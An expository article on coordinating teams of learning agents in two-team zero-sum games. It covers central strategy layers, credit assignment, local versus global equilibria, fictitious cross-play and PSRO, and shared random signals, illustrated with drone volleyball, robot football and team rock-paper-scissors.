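# Coordinating a team of agents through a central strategy layer in team-against-team games

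## Two teams, several players each, and a layer that sets the plan

In many games and robot contests, such as simulated football and drone volleyball, a team of software agents or robots has to cooperate while another team tries to beat it. The team's designers can let each player decide for itself or put a central decision-maker, the strategy layer, above the players. This layer sees the whole game, decides at intervals what the team will do, and sends each player an order, which the player carries out with its own control policy. Most work on the idea belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and takes its definitions of good play from game theory.

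In *VolleyBots*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a simulator for volleyball between two teams of three drones, each carrying a small racket, and kept the human limit of three hits per side. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) use the same simulator in *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, with the rule that no drone may hit the ball twice in a row. When a serve comes over the net, one drone must receive it, another must set the ball up, and the third must attack.

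If two drones chase the serve, no drone is waiting where the second touch should happen, so even a clean first hit drops to the floor on the team's own side and the team loses the rally. If the two drones collide and one falls, the rally ends sooner, because a team also loses when any of its drones hits the ground. In human volleyball, two teammates who touch the ball at the same moment use up two of their team's three hits, except during a block, according to NBC Olympics' *Overview of Olympic volleyball*. A drone team also loses the rally if all three drones hang back, each leaving the ball to a teammate. These failures can happen even when every drone flies well, because several ways of dividing the roles would work and the drones act on different ones.

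### The game, written down

A two-team zero-sum game states this situation in general terms. In the notation of Xu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Fictitious Cross-Play*, lightly adapted, it has these parts:

- A set of states $S$. In drone volleyball, a state $s$ holds the position and motion of the ball and of all six drones.
- For each player $i$, a set of actions $A_i$ and a private observation $o_i = O_i(s)$. A drone's action sets the thrust of its rotors. It observes its own condition fully, and the ball and the other drones only in part.
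- A transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that state $s'$ follows $s$ when the players of both teams together take the joint action $a$.
- One payoff per team, $r_1(s,a)$ and $r_2(s,a)$. Every player on a team receives that team's payoff.
- A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later payoffs count for less.

The two payoffs always cancel:

$$r_1(s,a) + r_2(s,a) = 0.$$

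Volleyball fits the definition well. Under USA Volleyball's *Abridged Indoor Rules 2025-2027* (2025), every completed rally gives one side a point, which can be counted as +1 for the winners and −1 for the losers. The drone version adds rare draws, worth zero to both teams. However, the rewards used in training may differ from the score. In the volleyball simulator, Xu and colleagues add small rewards for useful behaviour, such as moving towards the ball when a hit is due, because points alone come too rarely to guide learning. These added rewards need not sum to zero across the teams, even though the match itself is zero-sum.

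Private observations cause much of the difficulty. If the opponents' behaviour is fixed, the team faces a purely cooperative problem, which Amato (2024) describes in detail in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*. If every player could see the full state, a planner could solve this problem as though one agent chose all the actions, then give each player its part of the solution. This approach fails with partial views because each player has to act on its own observations so far. According to Amato, the computation needed to find the best joint policy is then essentially doubly exponential in the worst case.

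### Policies, learning and equilibrium

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Written $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$, it gives the probability that player $i$ takes action $a_i$ after observing $o_i$. A single observation can leave out something important, such as where the ball was a moment ago, so many policies use the player's whole history of observations and actions instead. The value of a policy depends on everybody else's. If $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the other players, teammates and opponents alike, then player $i$ can expect the return

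$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_i(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $r_i$ is the payoff of player $i$'s team. Reinforcement learning raises this number through practice. The player acts, receives payoffs, and adjusts its policy so that actions which led to better results become more likely.

A best response is the policy that scores highest against fixed policies of the others:

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

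The best response to an attacker that always hits to the left is to cover the left. If all the players on a team can change their policies together, the search is over joint policies, and the result is a team best response.

In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is already a best response to the rest. For every player $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i$,

$$J_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*).$$

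Suppose one attacker faces one defender, and an attack scores exactly when the defender covers the wrong side. An attacker that hits left 70% of the time loses 70% of the points to a defender that always covers left. If both choose sides by tossing a fair coin, each wins half the points and neither can do better by changing its policy alone, so this pair of policies is the equilibrium. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium using NashConv, the sum of what each player would gain by switching to its best response.

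The definition covers changes by only one player at a time. A team may therefore be stuck in a local equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing alone, without reaching a global equilibrium, where no team can gain even if all its players change together.

Self-play trains a policy without an outside opponent. The policy starts out random, plays against copies of itself, and moves step by step towards a best response to its own current behaviour, so its opponents improve as it does. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the policies over training has been proven to approach a Nash equilibrium for some self-play methods. Xu and colleagues point out in *Fictitious Cross-Play* that this proof does not carry over to teams whose members each learn on their own.

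### What each arrangement needs at match time

"Central" can describe how a team trains or how it plays, and the two are easily confused in discussions of team learning. There are three arrangements to distinguish.

Fully independent players have no central component. Each player learns from its own observations and payoffs using a single-agent method, and treats teammates and opponents as part of the environment. During a match, it needs only its own observations.

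Central training with separate execution uses extra information only during training, which can include the true state, everyone's actions or the teammates' policies. Training often uses a central critic, a network that estimates the value $Q(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ of a joint action, and these estimates guide updates to each player's policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the critic is not used after training, when every player acts on $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$ alone. Amato traces the approach to older work on team decisions, where a planner solved the problem for the whole team and then gave each member its part. He notes that nobody has formally defined the term, and he applies it to any use of information in training that the players will lack in play.

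At match time, such a team needs the same things as independent players. It may have learned good habits, such as having the drone on the left take serves to the left. But if the players need a new agreement, they can reach it only through what each of them sees, or through messages if the rules allow them.

With a strategy layer, the central part keeps running during the match. It needs a view of the whole game, or at least the players' combined views, and a channel to every player. The players need policies that take an order as an input. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) built such a team in *Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition*, with a coach that sees everything and players that see only part. They concede that, strictly speaking, this breaks the principle of separate execution, because some global information reaches the players while they act.

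The same paper has a small example of what that information can be worth. Each player $i$ has a skill level $c_i$ and either takes on a task ($u_i = 1$) or leaves it ($u_i = 0$). The team receives

$$R = \max_i c_i u_i + 1 - \sum_i u_i.$$

Suppose three players have skill levels 3, 2 and 1. If the best player goes alone, the team earns 3. If the second-best player joins, the team earns 2, and if all three go, it earns 1. As in the volleyball problem, only the best player should go. A team with fixed membership can discover this by trial and error, even if the players never learn each other's skill levels. When players join or leave, the old answer may be wrong. News of the change takes several steps to reach everyone if it passes from player to player, whereas a coach that sees the whole team can account for it in its next orders.

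A strategy layer can also choose the team's plan at random while keeping all the players coordinated. Players acting separately need a shared signal to do this, meaning a random draw that all teammates know and the opponents do not.

Full central control goes further than a strategy layer, with one program reading every player's observations and picking every player's action at each step. Amato notes that this assumes fast, free and perfect communication, and that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size. If each player has ten actions, a team of three has 1,000 joint actions and a team of eleven has 100 billion.

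| Arrangement | Central information in training | What the team needs at match time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent players | None | Each player's own observations |
| Central training, separate execution | Yes | Each player's own observations |
| Strategy layer | Usually | Each player's own observations, a wide view for the layer, and a channel for occasional orders |
| Full central control | Yes | All observations in one place and a command to every player at every step |

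### Orders on a slow clock, skills on a fast one

A strategy layer splits the team's decision-making into two levels. At certain decision times $t_0, t_1, t_2, \dots$ it looks at the state and chooses one order $z_i$ for each of its $N$ players:

$$(z_1, \dots, z_N) \sim \pi^{H}(\cdot \mid s_{t_k}).$$

Until the next decision time, each player acts on its own observation and its latest order:

$$a_i \sim \pi^{L}(\cdot \mid o_i, z_i).$$

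The superscripts stand for the high and low levels. An order may name a skill, give a target position, or be a list of numbers whose meaning the players learned in training. A skill is a low-level policy for one kind of behaviour, such as passing the ball.

In the rally described at the beginning, the strategy layer would order drone 1 to pass, then drone 2 to set, then drone 3 to attack, while keeping the others out of the way. Drone 2 would no longer have to predict whether drone 1 will go for the serve. Each drone's skill would still determine how to reach the ball, at what angle and with how much thrust.

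The two levels run at very different speeds. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the skills issue motor commands 50 times a second, or 750 commands per drone over the longest permitted rally of 15 seconds. The strategy layer acts only when a racket strikes the ball or the ball crosses the net, so a return with three touches involves four decisions, one as the ball arrives and one at each hit. Choosing well among a handful of team decisions is a much smaller problem than finding a good sequence of several hundred rotor commands for three drones at once, but it requires skills that already work.

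Because an order lasts for a while, the strategy layer has to judge it by everything that happens until the next one. Tang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Abstraction*, write this out for goals that last $\tau$ steps. The payoff credited to a goal chosen at time $t$ is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

after which the next choice begins. They also distinguish two ways of timing the choices. If all players change goals at the same moment, central decisions are easy to organise, but some players have to wait for the others or break off what they were doing. If each player changes when its own goal is finished, nobody waits, and coordination becomes harder.

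A team can have two levels of decision-making without a central strategy layer. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Opponent Modeling for Distributed Multi-agent Cooperation* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) gives each agent its own upper level, which selects a manoeuvre after predicting what the other agents will select. The paper's example is a group of cars changing lanes. No car receives orders, and agreement depends on how well the cars predict each other's choices.

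The idea of a manager that sets tasks for others goes back at least to 1993, when Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* described a hierarchy in which upper levels set tasks and lower levels earned reward for obeying. Only one sub-manager was active at each level. Ahilan and Dayan's *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the idea to one manager with several workers acting at once. A similar structure developed separately in robot football, where RoboCup, an international robotics contest, introduced a competition for coach programs in 2001.

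The RoboCup coach is a useful case because the competition's organisers worried about too much central control. *Know Thine Enemy* (Kuhlmann, Knox and Stone, 2006) describes a coach that had a perfect view of the whole field but could send advice only once every 30 seconds during play. The players heard the advice five seconds later, though this delay disappears when play stops. The simulator's manual, rcsoccersim's *Coach*, explains that without such limits, a coach could steer every action of its players.

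A drone team that receives new orders at every touch of the ball is much closer to full central control than a football team that receives two messages a minute. The football players have to handle whatever happens between messages on their own, including an outdated plan. Both teams have a strategy layer in the sense used here, but a result obtained with one frequency of orders need not hold for the other.

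## Why teammates trained separately settle for poor joint play

Players without a strategy layer, and players waiting for their next order, have to rely on habits from training. If each player learns those habits by itself, the team often ends up in a local equilibrium.

### Everyone else keeps changing

A lone learner in a fixed world can trust its past experience. In a team, that experience goes out of date whenever somebody else learns something. If $\pi_{-i}^{(k)}$ stands for everybody else's policies after $k$ updates, then in general

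$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^{(k+1)}) \neq J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^{(k)}).$$

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that a player's expected return can change when other players change their policies, even if its own policy and the rules of the game stay the same. The convergence proofs for single-agent reinforcement learning assume a fixed environment, so they don't apply here.

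Teammates trained separately must each adapt to partners who are also changing, which researchers call non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem. Suppose drone 1 misses many serves early in training, and drone 2 learns to cover for it. Drone 1 then improves and starts going for the same serves, so the covering that used to save rallies now causes collisions. If both drones react by backing off, the ball drops between them. Each correction made sense given how the other drone had been playing.

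The effect grows stronger the less the players know about each other's policies, according to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026). This is one argument for central training, and it is why Kim, Vecchietti and colleagues (2021), in *Two-stage training algorithm for AI robot soccer*, gave the training program for five-a-side robots access to the full state and everyone's actions. The immediate result of a given joint action stays the same even if a teammate now chooses its part less often, but estimates of later payoffs still drift because they depend on what everyone does next.

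### Credit for a shared result

A shared payoff does not show what each player contributed. Suppose drone 1 can set the ball high or low, drone 2 can attack hard or softly, and the team's chances of winning the rally are as follows:

| | Drone 2 attacks hard | Drone 2 attacks softly |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 sets high | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Drone 1 sets low | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If both drones choose each option half the time, the average chance is 0.5. In one rally, drone 1 sets high and drone 2 attacks softly, which is worth 0.6. A learning rule that compares this value with the average credits both drones with +0.1, so it makes the soft attack more likely, even though a hard attack would have been worth 0.9.

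Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proposed a separate comparison for each player. For player $i$, the method starts from the central critic's value $Q(s,a)$ for the team's joint action $a$. It then subtracts the average value over the actions that this player might have taken, while holding its teammates' actions $a_{-i}$ fixed:

$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s,(a_{-i},a_i')\big).$$

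Here $h_i$ is the player's history of observations and actions. The result, the counterfactual advantage, is positive if the player did better than it usually would have in the same circumstances. In the example,

$$A_1 = 0.6 - (0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1) = +0.25,$$

$$A_2 = 0.6 - (0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6) = -0.15.$$

The high set gains credit and the soft attack loses it. A shared signal would eventually push drone 2 away from soft attacks too, because they win only 35% of rallies on average, but this would take many rallies to cancel out the effect of drone 1's choices. The noise gets worse as more teammates experiment at once.

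An older technique, difference rewards, compares the team's reward with what it would have been if one player had taken a default action. That takes an extra simulation for each player and a sensible choice of default. Foerster and colleagues' critic needs neither. It also needs only one output for each action of the player in question, whereas a network with an output for every joint action of five players with ten actions each would need 100,000. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the idea to teams of language models. The paper proves that subtracting a counterfactual baseline does not bias an agent's updates, provided the baseline is independent of that agent's own sampled actions.

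Designers can also write a separate reward for each role. Kim and colleagues gave their goalkeeper, defenders and forwards role rewards for such things as keeping to an expected position. They trained on these and on a team reward in turn at every time step. However, Foerster and colleagues point out that individual rewards often fail to encourage a player to sacrifice its own score for the team's.

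Even with better credit assignment, teammates can settle for poor joint play, because the counterfactual advantage measures what happens when one player changes and its teammates stay as they are. Foerster and colleagues prove convergence only to a locally optimal policy, which may be far from the best one.

### Changes that pay only when everyone makes them

Separate learners can miss a joint action that a central controller would find at once. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example with two players and three actions each, in which the best pair of actions earns 10. If a player chooses its action from that pair while its partner is still trying actions at random, the partner usually doesn't choose the matching one, so the player's action looks poor on average. This is called relative overgeneralisation.

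*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows the same thing with two players who each move along a line. They earn most if both stand at position 2, but if one of them strays to 1 or 3, they lose 10. They earn less at position 4, but mistakes there do less harm. Learners that maximise their average payoff tend to settle at 4. Optimistic learners, which give more weight to good outcomes, reach position 2 more reliably. They also accept more risk, which could lead to losses if the partner stays unreliable.

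Players can converge to inferior joint play even when each player's reward depends only on its own state and action. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) constructs a two-player example in which this happens because one player's next state depends on the other's current state.

With an opposing team, the trap can become much deeper. In *Fictitious Cross-Play*, Xu and colleagues describe a game between two teams of $N$ players, in which every player chooses 0 or 1. Let $|x|$ be the number of 1s in the first team's joint action $x$, and $|y|$ the number in the second team's. The first team receives

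$$U(x,y) = \begin{cases} |x| - |y| & \text{if each team has at least one 1,}\\ \epsilon\,|y| & \text{if } x \text{ is all 0s and } y \text{ is not all 1s,}\\ C & \text{if } x \text{ is all 0s and } y \text{ is all 1s,}\end{cases}$$

and the second team receives the negative of this. Swapping the teams' places covers the remaining cases. The constant $\epsilon$ is much smaller than $C$, and $C$ is much smaller than $N$.

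Take $N = 10$, $C = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. As long as both teams have at least one 1, the team with more 1s wins by the difference. A team of ten 0s is an exception and beats every other line-up, usually by a tiny margin. Suppose both teams start with ten 1s and some players on the first team switch to 0:

| Players who switch to 0 | First team's payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 |
| 5 | −5 |
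| 9 | −9 |
| 10 | +1 |

When both teams play ten 1s, a team that switches $k$ players to 0 loses $k$ points if $k$ is below ten, and gains one point if it switches all ten. This is a local equilibrium because no player can gain by switching alone, but it is not a global equilibrium because either team can gain by switching all ten. Ten 0s against ten 0s is the global equilibrium. From there, a team that switches some of its players to 1 loses 0.01 points for each of them, and a team that switches all ten loses one point.

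Team exploitability puts a number on the difference. It adds up what each side could earn by playing its team best response against the other side's current policy:

$$e(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \max_{\pi_1'} U_1(\pi_1', \pi_2) + \max_{\pi_2'} U_2(\pi_1, \pi_2').$$

When everyone plays 1, each side could earn 1 if all ten of its players switched to 0, so the team exploitability is 2. When everyone plays 0, neither side can earn more than 0, so the team exploitability is 0.

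A single decision-maker for all ten players could compare ten 1s with ten 0s directly, without going through the losing combinations in between. Xu and colleagues make this point about AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II. One policy controls all its units, so a match is a two-player game and has no local equilibria of this type. A strategy layer could likewise order all ten players to switch at once, if its possible orders include that plan.

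### How often self-play misses the better equilibrium

Xu and colleagues prove that a wide class of learning methods settles for poor joint play in this way. They call a method preference-preserving if it never shifts probability from one action to another that has never looked better, and if it responds more strongly to larger differences in value. The class includes fictitious self-play, multiplicative weights and counterfactual regret minimisation, and some of its methods are proven to find the equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

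Let $p_i$ be the probability, at the start of training, that all of player $i$'s teammates choose 0. According to the theorem, a preference-preserving method in self-play cannot reach the global equilibrium if, for every player,

$$p_i \le \frac{1}{N + 1 + 2C + \epsilon}.$$

With the numbers above, the threshold is $1/13.01$, or about 0.077. If every player starts by tossing a fair coin, the chance that nine teammates all choose 0 is $(1/2)^9$, or about 0.002, which is nearly forty times too small. If the starting probabilities are themselves random, the chance of avoiding poor joint play shrinks exponentially as the team grows.

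The theorem guarantees failure below the threshold but does not guarantee success above it. If all ten players start with the same probability of choosing 0, the payoffs imply that self-play reaches the global equilibrium only if that probability is about 98% or higher. The opponent is a copy of the team, so it shifts towards 0 as the team does, and the team gains less from completing the switch as fewer opposing players choose 1.

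A fixed opponent removes this interaction. The task is then purely cooperative, and a joint policy that scores better today will still score better tomorrow. Against a fixed team of ten 1s, a player who switches to 0 gains 10 if its nine teammates have already switched and loses 1 otherwise. If the teammates have all switched with probability $p$, the expected gain is

$$10p - (1-p) = 11p - 1,$$

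which is positive when $p$ exceeds $1/11$, or about 0.091. Each player then needs to start at about 77%, compared with 98% in self-play. Against a fixed team of ten 0s, every starting point leads to the global equilibrium. Xu and colleagues prove the general result that a fixed opponent of either type strictly enlarges the set of good starting points.

A larger set may still be too small. For example, ten coin-tossing players start at 0.002, far below 0.091, so they would also fail against the fixed team of 1s. Making the problem cooperative stops the opponent from changing its strategy, but the team still needs a way to search for joint changes.

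### Training against saved opponents

Several methods save policies during training and use them as fixed opponents. They differ in what they keep, what they restart, and what they train against.

| Method | Keeps | Restarts from scratch | Trains against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | One current policy | Nothing | Itself |
| Fictitious self-play | The current policy and its earlier versions | Nothing | Itself and its earlier versions |
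| Policy-space response oracles | A pool of finished policies | The new policy, in every round | A fixed mixture of the pool |
| Fictitious cross-play: main policy | The current policy and its earlier versions | Nothing | Itself, its earlier versions and the counter policies |
| Fictitious cross-play: counter policies | All finished counter policies | The new counter policy, in every round | Earlier versions of the main policy |

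Fictitious self-play trains a policy against the average of its past versions, which discourages it from forgetting how to beat old strategies. This is of limited help to a team, because if all the earlier versions drifted towards ten 1s, playing against them gives the team no reason to switch strategies.

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, builds up a pool of policies in rounds:

1. It starts with one random policy.
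2. It plays the policies in the pool against each other and records the payoffs in a table.
3. From this table it calculates a mixture, which gives the probability of meeting each policy. The mixture may be the equilibrium of the game restricted to the pool, or simply equal shares.
4. It trains a new team from scratch as a team best response to that mixture, which does not change during the round.
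5. It adds the new team to the pool and returns to step 2.

If step 4 finds team best responses, PSRO treats each team as one player and keeps its two-player guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. The restart requires a lot of training, because every new team has to relearn basic skills such as passing. Xu and colleagues tried to reduce this training by starting each new team from an earlier one. In small matrix games, PSRO then got stuck in the same local equilibria as self-play.

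Fictitious cross-play trains a main policy, which never restarts, and a counter policy, which restarts every round. The main policy plays against itself with a set probability (0.2 by default) and otherwise plays saved opponents, most often the ones that beat it. The counter policy trains only against earlier versions of the main policy, favoring those of about its own strength. The method saves both policies at the end of each round.

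The ten-player game shows how this can free the main policy. Suppose the main policy plays ten 1s and a counter policy finds ten 0s. Against that counter policy the main team loses 1, but if a single player switches to 0, the loss falls to 0.09. Each player therefore has its own reason to switch, as long as the main policy meets the counter policy in more than about half its games. This works only if the counter policy finds ten 0s. Xu and colleagues tested the game with only three players per team and $C = 1.5$, which is much easier than with ten players. When players choose by coin toss, both of a player's teammates play 0 with probability 0.25, just above the 0.22 needed against a fixed team of 1s. Fictitious cross-play reached the global equilibrium in 85 steps and the equilibrium version of PSRO in 102. After 1,000 steps, the self-play methods still had an exploitability of over 1.4.

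In a larger matrix game from the same paper, players earn points by gathering, but two attackers together can take everything from a team with no defender. A single attacker achieves nothing, so teams trained by self-play send everyone to gather and never learn to attack. Fictitious cross-play found the global equilibrium when the main policy played itself in up to 60% of its games, but at 80% it ended in the local one.

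### Results in larger games

Xu and colleagues (2023) also ran experiments on MAgent Battle, a grid combat game with three players on each side. Each method had a training budget of 100 million frames. Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in a game of this size, so the researchers trained new opponents against each finished team and measured how much those opponents gained. They also computed Elo ratings, which express relative strength based on match results.

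| Method | Estimated exploitability | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious cross-play | 10.62 | 1832 |
| Fictitious self-play | 21.21 | 1627 |
| PSRO, equilibrium mixture | 22.54 | 1544 |
| PSRO, equal shares | 24.63 | 1495 |
| Self-play | 28.66 | 782 |

Fictitious cross-play was half as exploitable as the next best method, and its lead of 205 Elo points means winning roughly three games in four. The teams' behaviour fits the theory. Players trained by self-play stayed at the edge of the map and attacked anyone who approached. A player who advanced alone would have faced three opponents, so nobody advanced. The fictitious cross-play team waited for a chance and then attacked together.

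Although PSRO has a better guarantee, it did no better here than fictitious self-play, because the budget allowed only 20 rounds and the game has a vast number of strategies. The exploitability of 10.62 is also far from zero in a game where a kill earns 10 points, and stronger test opponents might have found more weaknesses.

In simulated 11-a-side football, the fictitious cross-play team won over 94% of its matches against both the hardest built-in opponent and TiKick, a team trained first by imitation, outscoring them by at least 2.7 goals per game on average. *Learning Global Nash Equilibrium in Team Competitive Games with Generalized Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) generalised the method and again reported over 94% wins. A high win rate against a few opponents is weaker evidence than low exploitability, because a different opponent might still exploit a weakness in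 the team's play.

Giving all teammates the same policy simplifies the search for a team's best response, because training has only one policy to improve. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* that this can rule out the best play when teammates have different roles. If two players see the same thing and share one policy, they cannot reliably choose different actions, because the policy would have to give both actions a probability of 1. In one small game, a version of PSRO with shared policies stopped at an exploitability of about 2.95. Exploitability fell below one millionth when teammates had separate policies that were updated one at a time, with each update taking account of the ones before it.

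The one-after-another rule guarantees that the team's return never falls from one update to the next. This is useful in many games, but it can't get the team out of the ten-player trap, where the first nine switches all lower the return.

Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2024), in *Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games*, prove that separate learners can come close to a global equilibrium if they follow a different rule. In each round, a player either repeats its last action or chooses a new one in response to its teammates' latest actions and the opponents' average past play. When choosing, it usually picks the best action, but a temperature $\tau$ controls how often it picks a worse one. Repeating actions keeps teammates from all changing at once, and the occasional worse choices allow the team to leave a local equilibrium.

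If one player per team updates at a time, long-run exploitability is at most $\tau \log |A|$, where $\tau$ is the temperature and $|A|$ is the number of joint actions of all players in the game. The ten-player game has $2^{20}$ joint actions, so at $\tau = 0.1$, the usual setting in the paper's simulations, the bound is about 1.39, compared with 2 in the trap. A lower temperature tightens the bound but makes escape slower. Even at 0.1, a player takes an action that loses one point only about once in 22,000 choices, and nine players would have to do so before the tenth had anything to gain. Donmez and colleagues give no guarantee on speed.

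In their simulations with two teams of four, players who decided separately using the new rule came close to the global equilibrium, while those using smoothed fictitious play or multiplicative weights did not. Teams converged faster when their players decided in pairs, and fastest when all four acted as one decision-maker. In a test with three teams, learning was much faster against opponents who did not change.

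### Pausing the leading team

In *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built small robot cars that carry blocks and fold-out ramps. Two teams race to build a two-floor structure, and there is one block too few for both to finish. When one team's success rate passes a threshold in training, the researchers pause its training and train only the other team against this fixed opponent. Once the weaker team has found a counter-strategy and passed the threshold itself, they swap.

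The researchers paused one team while the other learned so that the learners would face a stationary environment. Pausing does not address changes among teammates, so they also used a central value estimate in training and one set of policy weights per team. Unlike in fictitious cross-play, each team trains against only the latest version of its opponent, so it could forget how to beat earlier versions. The paper has no comparison with unpaused training, so the benefit of pausing is unmeasured. The cars learned to interfere with their opponents. Some carried a block into the other team's area to obstruct its building, and others took a block from the rival structure to finish their own.

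Training took place in a fast simulator where all robots complete their actions at the same moment. In a second, more realistic simulator, as in the real arena, turning takes longer than driving straight, and a robot starting from rest needs more time than one already moving. The two teams' combined win rate under the basic method fell from 72.75% in the first simulator to 43.33% in the second, so many more contests ended with neither team finishing.

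Cars that had learned to act at the same time as their teammates now had teammates that were still halfway through a move. Zhao and colleagues collected these situations from the second simulator and started further training in the first simulator from them. They also randomly replaced 30% of actions with a stop to imitate failed moves. With both changes, success in the second simulator rose to 66.67%, although each of these figures is based on only 30 contests.

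## What a shared plan is worth against an opponent

Methods such as fictitious cross-play help a team escape a local equilibrium, but the team's improved play may still be predictable. In many games, any fixed plan loses to an opponent who expects it, so the team has to randomise. Teammates who randomise separately cannot produce every mixture of joint plans, and an opponent can exploit this.

### Team rock-paper-scissors

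Xu, Liang and colleagues' paper on fictitious cross-play gives an example of rock-paper-scissors with two players on each team. Each player picks 0 or 1, and the two picks decide the team's move. Two 0s make Rock, two 1s make Scissors, and one of each makes Paper. (The rules printed in the paper swap Paper and Scissors, but its analysis works only with the version given here.) The winning team gets 1 point, the losing team gets −1, and a tie is worth 0.

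If all four players pick 1, both teams play Scissors and tie. A player who switches alone changes its team's move to Paper, which loses to Scissors. If both teammates switch, they play Rock and win. In the paper's experiments, self-play and fictitious self-play got stuck at Scissors. At the global equilibrium, each team plays Rock, Paper and Scissors equally often.

Two teammates with separate coins cannot play that mixture. Suppose one picks 0 with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$. The team's moves then have the probabilities

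$$R = pq, \qquad P = p(1-q) + q(1-p), \qquad S = (1-p)(1-q).$$

For Rock and Scissors to be equally likely, $pq$ must equal $1 - (p+q) + pq$, so $p + q = 1$. An equal three-way mixture also requires $pq = 1/3$, which is impossible because two numbers that add up to 1 have a product of at most 1/4.

How well can the team do with separate coins? Write $s = p + q$ and $m = pq$. The team's average payoff against each opposing move is:

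| Opponent's move | Team's average payoff | In terms of $s$ and $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | $P - S$ | $2s - 3m - 1$ |
| Paper | $S - R$ | $1 - s$ |
| Scissors | $R - P$ | $3m - s$ |

An opponent who knows $p$ and $q$ will choose the move with the lowest of these values. Call that value $v$. The team wants to make $v$ as high as possible. For a given sum $s$, the product $m$ is at most $s^2/4$, which it reaches when $p = q$, so the rows for Paper and Scissors give

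$$v \le 1 - s \qquad \text{and} \qquad v \le \tfrac{3}{4}s^2 - s.$$

The limit from Paper falls as $s$ grows, while the limit from Scissors rises once $s$ is above 2/3. They meet when $\tfrac{3}{4}s^2 = 1$, at $s = 2/\sqrt{3}$. Below $s = 2/3$, the payoffs against Rock and Scissors add up to $s - 1$, so the lower of the two is worse than −1/6. The best choice is therefore $p = q = 1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.577, and the team can guarantee

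$$v = 1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{3}} \approx -0.155.$$

This is better than the −0.25 the team would get against Scissors if both players tossed fair coins, but it is still a loss.

A shared signal removes the loss. Before each round, the teammates draw a random number from 1 to 3 that the opponents can't see. On a 1 they both pick 0, on a 2 one picks 0 and the other picks 1, as agreed beforehand, and on a 3 they both pick 1. Each move now comes up a third of the time, and the team averages 0 against any opponent. It cannot guarantee more, because the opponents could use the same method.

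The draw has to stay secret because an opponent who learns it wins every time. If it leaks in a fraction $\ell$ of rounds, the team averages $-\ell$. In this game, a shared signal that leaks more than about 15.5% of the time is worse than separate coins.

With separate coins, the game also has no global equilibrium, because whatever probabilities the two teams choose, at least one of them can gain by changing its players' choices together. Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, note that team games have no minimax theorem. Under that theorem, a player in a two-player zero-sum game can secure the same average payoff whether it reveals its probabilities first or sees the opponent's. In team rock-paper-scissors, a team with separate coins can guarantee only −0.155 if it reveals its probabilities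 first, but at least +0.155 if the other team does.

### Randomising separately or together

Von Stengel and Koller introduced the team-maxmin equilibrium in 1997 for a team facing a single opponent. Each of the $N$ teammates chooses its own probabilities $x_i$, and the opponent then does as much damage as possible with a strategy $y$. The team looks for

$$\max_{x_1, \dots, x_N} \; \min_y \; U(x_1, \dots, x_N, y),$$

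where $U$ is the team's expected payoff and the teammates' random choices are independent. Against one opponent, this is the local equilibrium that is best for the team. Against an opposing team it is still the best guarantee, but it need not be an equilibrium, as rock-paper-scissors shows.

In the version with correlation, the team chooses one probability distribution $\mu$ over joint actions:

$$\max_{\mu} \; \min_y \; U(\mu, y).$$

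A shared signal makes this possible because the teammates can use it to draw a joint action from $\mu$ and each play their part. Both definitions assume that the opponent knows the team's probabilities and plays a best response to them. A team that expects weaker opponents might prefer a different standard, such as keeping its largest regret small.

*Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues, 2021) includes a simple game that shows how much the definitions can differ. Two teammates and one opponent each choose left or right without seeing the others' choices. The team earns $K$ if both teammates match the opponent, and nothing otherwise. If the teammates flip separate coins, the most the team can guarantee is $K/4$ on average. If they share a coin that sends both left or both right, the team can guarantee $K/2$,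 because the teammates no longer pick different sides half the time.

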